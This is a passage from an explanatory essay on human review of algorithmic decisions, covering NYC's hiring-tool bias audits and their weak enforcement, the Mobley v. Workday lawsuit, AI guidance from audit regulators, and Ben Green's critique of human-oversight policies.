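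For tools that select or classify people, the auditor calculates the selection rate for each sex, each racial or ethnic group, and combinations such as Hispanic women. The auditor then divides each group's rate by the highest group's rate to get what the rules call an impact ratio.

For tools that score applicants, the auditor calculates the share of each group that scores above the median for all applicants. If 60 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women score above it, the women's ratio is 0.40 / 0.60 = 0.67. This method can miss a gap among higher scores. If an employer interviews only the top 5%, and nearly all of them are men, the share of women above the median is a poor measure of who gets an interview.

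The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.67 and keep using the tool, although other laws against discrimination still apply. The auditor may also draw on data from other employers that use the same tool, so the published ratio may describe a different group of applicants from the employer's own.

The audit covers the tool's recommendations but not the reviewer's decisions. Suppose 1,000 men and 1,000 women apply for jobs at a hotel chain. The software recommends 500 men and 400 women, a ratio of women to men of 0.80. Recruiters read the recommended applications and invite 200 of the men and 100 of the women, which lowers the ratio to 0.50. The published audit would still show 0.80. It would also leave out the choices of recruiters like those at Jobindex, who contacted relatively more women than their list recommended.

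### What investigators found in New York

Few employers seem to publish audits. *Null Compliance* (2024) checked 391 employers and found audit reports from 18 and notices to applicants from 13. The study could not determine how many of the others were breaking the law, because a company without a report might not use such a tool, might have decided that its recruiters' role put the tool outside the law, or might have ignored the law.

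The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces the law, has the same difficulty. In December 2025, New York State Comptroller Thomas DiNapoli published an audit of its work. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the audit called enforcement "ineffective", citing problems with complaints and inaccurate compliance reviews. According to the announcement republished by 100 Percent Bronx (2025), the department had trouble identifying violations when employers did not disclose their use of AI or post a bias audit.

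RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026) reports that the Comptroller's team looked at 32 companies and found 17 instances of potential non-compliance, while the city department had found one. Some of the 17 may not be violations, because an employer might be able to show that its tool falls outside the law. Even if only half were violations, the department would have missed most of them.

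Relying on complaints is unlikely to work, because applicants who don't know that software screened them won't complain about it. Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* also lists limited proactive enforcement and inadequate reviews of bias audits among the problems. The department agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations. Better enforcement would produce more audits, but they would still not cover what recruiters do after the tool has finished.

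### Mobley v. Workday and the vendor's responsibility

An American lawsuit could make software vendors directly liable for hiring decisions. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that screened applicants with software from Workday. According to *Algorithm as Agent* (Chang, 2026), he was turned down every time, often within minutes and frequently before anyone at the employer had opened his application. In February 2023, Mobley sued Workday rather than the employers.

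American employment discrimination law applies mainly to employers and employment agencies, but it can also cover an employer's agents. In 2024, the federal court in Northern California decided that Workday was not an employment agency, because nothing showed that it recruited candidates. Akin Gump's *Court Allows Discrimination Claims Against AI Hiring Tool to Proceed* (2026) explains that the court accepted Workday could be an agent because its customers had plausibly delegated to it their traditional task of rejecting and advancing candidates.

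"Plausibly" means Mobley's claims were strong enough for the case to continue. The court has not found that the software discriminated or that employers had delegated these decisions.

Under the agent theory, an employer that hands screening to a vendor can still be liable for the result, but applicants may also be able to sue the vendor. Suing the vendor is useful when its software has screened the same person for 100 employers, because each employer sees only its own rejection of that person.

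Human review could become important evidence about whether an employer delegated hiring decisions to Workday. If the employer's recruiters read every application and often departed from Workday's recommendations, Workday could say that it supplied information and the employer decided, much as SCHUFA said about lenders. That argument is weaker if a rejection went out at two in the morning and nobody had opened the file. Both the vendor and the employer therefore have a reason to show that people were involved, but this doesn't prove that applicants were treated equally.

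In May 2025, the court preliminarily allowed the age discrimination claim to proceed as a collective action, which other applicants can join. People aged 40 and over had until 7 March 2026 to join, according to Wiggins Childs' *Federal court authorizes notice in lawsuit challenging AI hiring software* (2026), a press release from law firms. Maynard Nexsen's *Emerging Liability for AI-Driven Hiring Tools* reports that claims about unequal effects by race, sex, age and disability have survived Workday's attempts to have them dismissed.

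Workday argued in January 2026 that the federal age discrimination law doesn't let job applicants sue over unequal effects. HR Dive reports that two federal appeals courts have taken this view, while the California district court disagreed in 2017. Workday says the 2017 decision is no longer valid after *Loper Bright*, a 2024 Supreme Court ruling that ended judges' duty to defer to agencies' reasonable readings of unclear laws. The Justice Department's 2026 opinion against liability for unequal effects doesn't bind courts in private lawsuits like this one, but it could encourage defendants to make similar arguments.

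If the case goes to trial, the two sides will probably have to analyse how applicants of different ages and races fared. A lawsuit can thus produce the measurement that other rules don't require, but only years later, and only if someone suspects discrimination and finds lawyers willing to take the case.

### What audit regulators have said

Accounting regulators deal with directional bias and ordinary errors, not group bias. The auditor remains responsible for the opinion on a company's accounts whatever software the firm uses, so review is part of the job regardless of the type of AI system.

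In the United Kingdom, the Financial Reporting Council (FRC) published its first guidance on AI in audits on 26 June 2025. The guidance works through a hypothetical AI tool and explains what auditors need to document (FRC, 2025). The FRC's *Thematic Review* (2025), published the same day, examined how the six largest firms certify automated tools before auditors use them.

The review found "no formal monitoring performed by the firms to quantify the audit quality impact", as quoted in Scottish Financial News' *FRC*. The six firms (Deloitte, EY, KPMG, PwC, BDO and Forvis Mazars) mainly tracked how much auditors used the tools.

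Usage figures can't show whether a tool helps. Suppose a firm knows that its auditors used an AI system to check loan-loss estimates at 90 of its 100 bank clients. The auditors may have caught more over-optimistic estimates than before, or they may have dismissed the system's figures and accepted management's. Comparing the final estimates with later defaults would help the firm tell which happened.

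The FRC added guidance on generative and agentic AI on 30 March 2026, which it describes as the first such guidance from any audit regulator in the world (*Innovative new guidance supports audit firm adoption of emerging AI technologies*, 2026). Agentic systems carry out a series of steps with little supervision, so a reviewer may see only the end result of many choices. The guidance sets out how firms can reduce the risks to audit quality while benefiting from the tools.

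The PCAOB, the American audit regulator, has mostly stressed the auditor's authority. *Artificial Intelligence and Cryptocurrency*, a speech about the board's advisory group, suggests that "human-in-the-lead" may be a better aim than "human-in-the-loop", and says the regulator can't take a wait-and-see approach. The law firm King & Spalding reports that the acting chair, George Botic, warned that AI may erode auditors' professional scepticism if it influences their judgement without robust governance. NYSSCPA, New York's society of accountants, reports the same warning from PCAOB officials in December 2025.

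These statements contain no instructions for reviewing an AI system's estimate and no figures on whether American firms measure the effect of their tools. Firms largely believe that existing standards allow them to use AI, but the PCAOB has not formally confirmed this, according to CalCPA's *AI standard setting regulation in audit part 1*. In late 2025, PCAOB staff published examples of how to judge whether electronic information is reliable. Auditors asked for more regular guidance in 2026, according to Bloomberg Law's *Audit Board Pressed to Redesign Oversight for AI, Fraud Risks*. The federal agency that supervises the mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac wants the PCAOB to concentrate on fraud, difficult valuations and the way managers review controls.

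The PCAOB mainly warns about auditors trusting AI too much, but in the experiments on complex estimates, auditors often trusted it too little and left management's bias in the accounts. An auditor who takes "human-in-the-lead" as a reason to discount the AI's figure could make the same mistake. A firm can tell whether its auditors trust AI too much or too little only by measuring results.

### Can a human reviewer legitimise a flawed system?

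Requiring a human reviewer may do harm if reviewers can't do what the law expects. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Ben Green (2022) surveyed 41 policies. Some restrict decisions that software makes alone, some stress that officials are free to depart from its advice, and others require human involvement to be "meaningful".

Green argues that people are mostly unable to provide the oversight these policies call for, and that the policies then legitimise flawed algorithms by creating a false sense of security. Agencies can adopt a controversial system without fixing it, and when it causes harm, they and the vendor can shift the blame to the staff who were supposed to supervise it.

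For example, a city wants to buy software that flags benefit claims for possible fraud. Councillors object that it flags immigrants twice as often as others with similar claims. The agency replies that a caseworker will review every flagged claim, and the council approves the purchase. A year later, a family wrongly loses its benefits. The agency blames the caseworker, who had four minutes for the file and no way to know how often the software flagged immigrants.

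The evidence for the first step is fairly strong, although it varies with the task. The second step is harder to test because it depends on what would have happened without the promise of review. The council might have rejected the software, or it might have bought it anyway and let it stop benefits automatically, which would have been worse for the family. A survey of policies can show that the rules let agencies avoid responsibility, but not how often the promise of review leads an agency to buy a bad system it would otherwise have rejected.

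Green proposes that an agency first justify using an algorithm at all and show evidence that its planned form of human oversight works. The public could then review that case, and the agency would need democratic approval before adopting the system. Before the council voted, the city in the example would have to test whether caseworkers correct the software's bias. Article 27 of the AI Act requires public bodies to describe their oversight in advance, but not to show that it works.

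Defenders of human review can accept most of this evidence and still want a reviewer for reasons other than catching group bias. One reason is that people can contest a decision with a reviewer, who can consider facts the system never had, such as why an applicant's income fell last year, and change the result. The Dutch parents who successfully objected to childcare benefit decisions needed someone with the power to overturn those decisions.

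The other reason is that someone has to give reasons for a decision and answer for it to a manager or a court, and software can't do that. If no person took part in rejecting Mobley's applications, nobody at those companies could explain the decisions from their own knowledge.

Holding a caseworker responsible is fair only if the caseworker had enough time and information, and the authority to decide differently. Otherwise, the caseworker is the scapegoat that Green describes. Article 26 of the AI Act could help, because it makes the organisation responsible for ensuring that reviewers have the competence, authority and support they need.

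Contestability also has limited reach. Suppose a lender's software wrongly rejects 150 women, and 10% of them ask for a review. If the reviewer corrects two-thirds of these 15 cases, ten women get their loans and 140 remain rejected. Most of those 140 may never suspect an error. But the 15 complaints could help the other women too, if the reviewer notices that nearly all of the complaints come from graduates of women's colleges and asks the lender to rescore every application.
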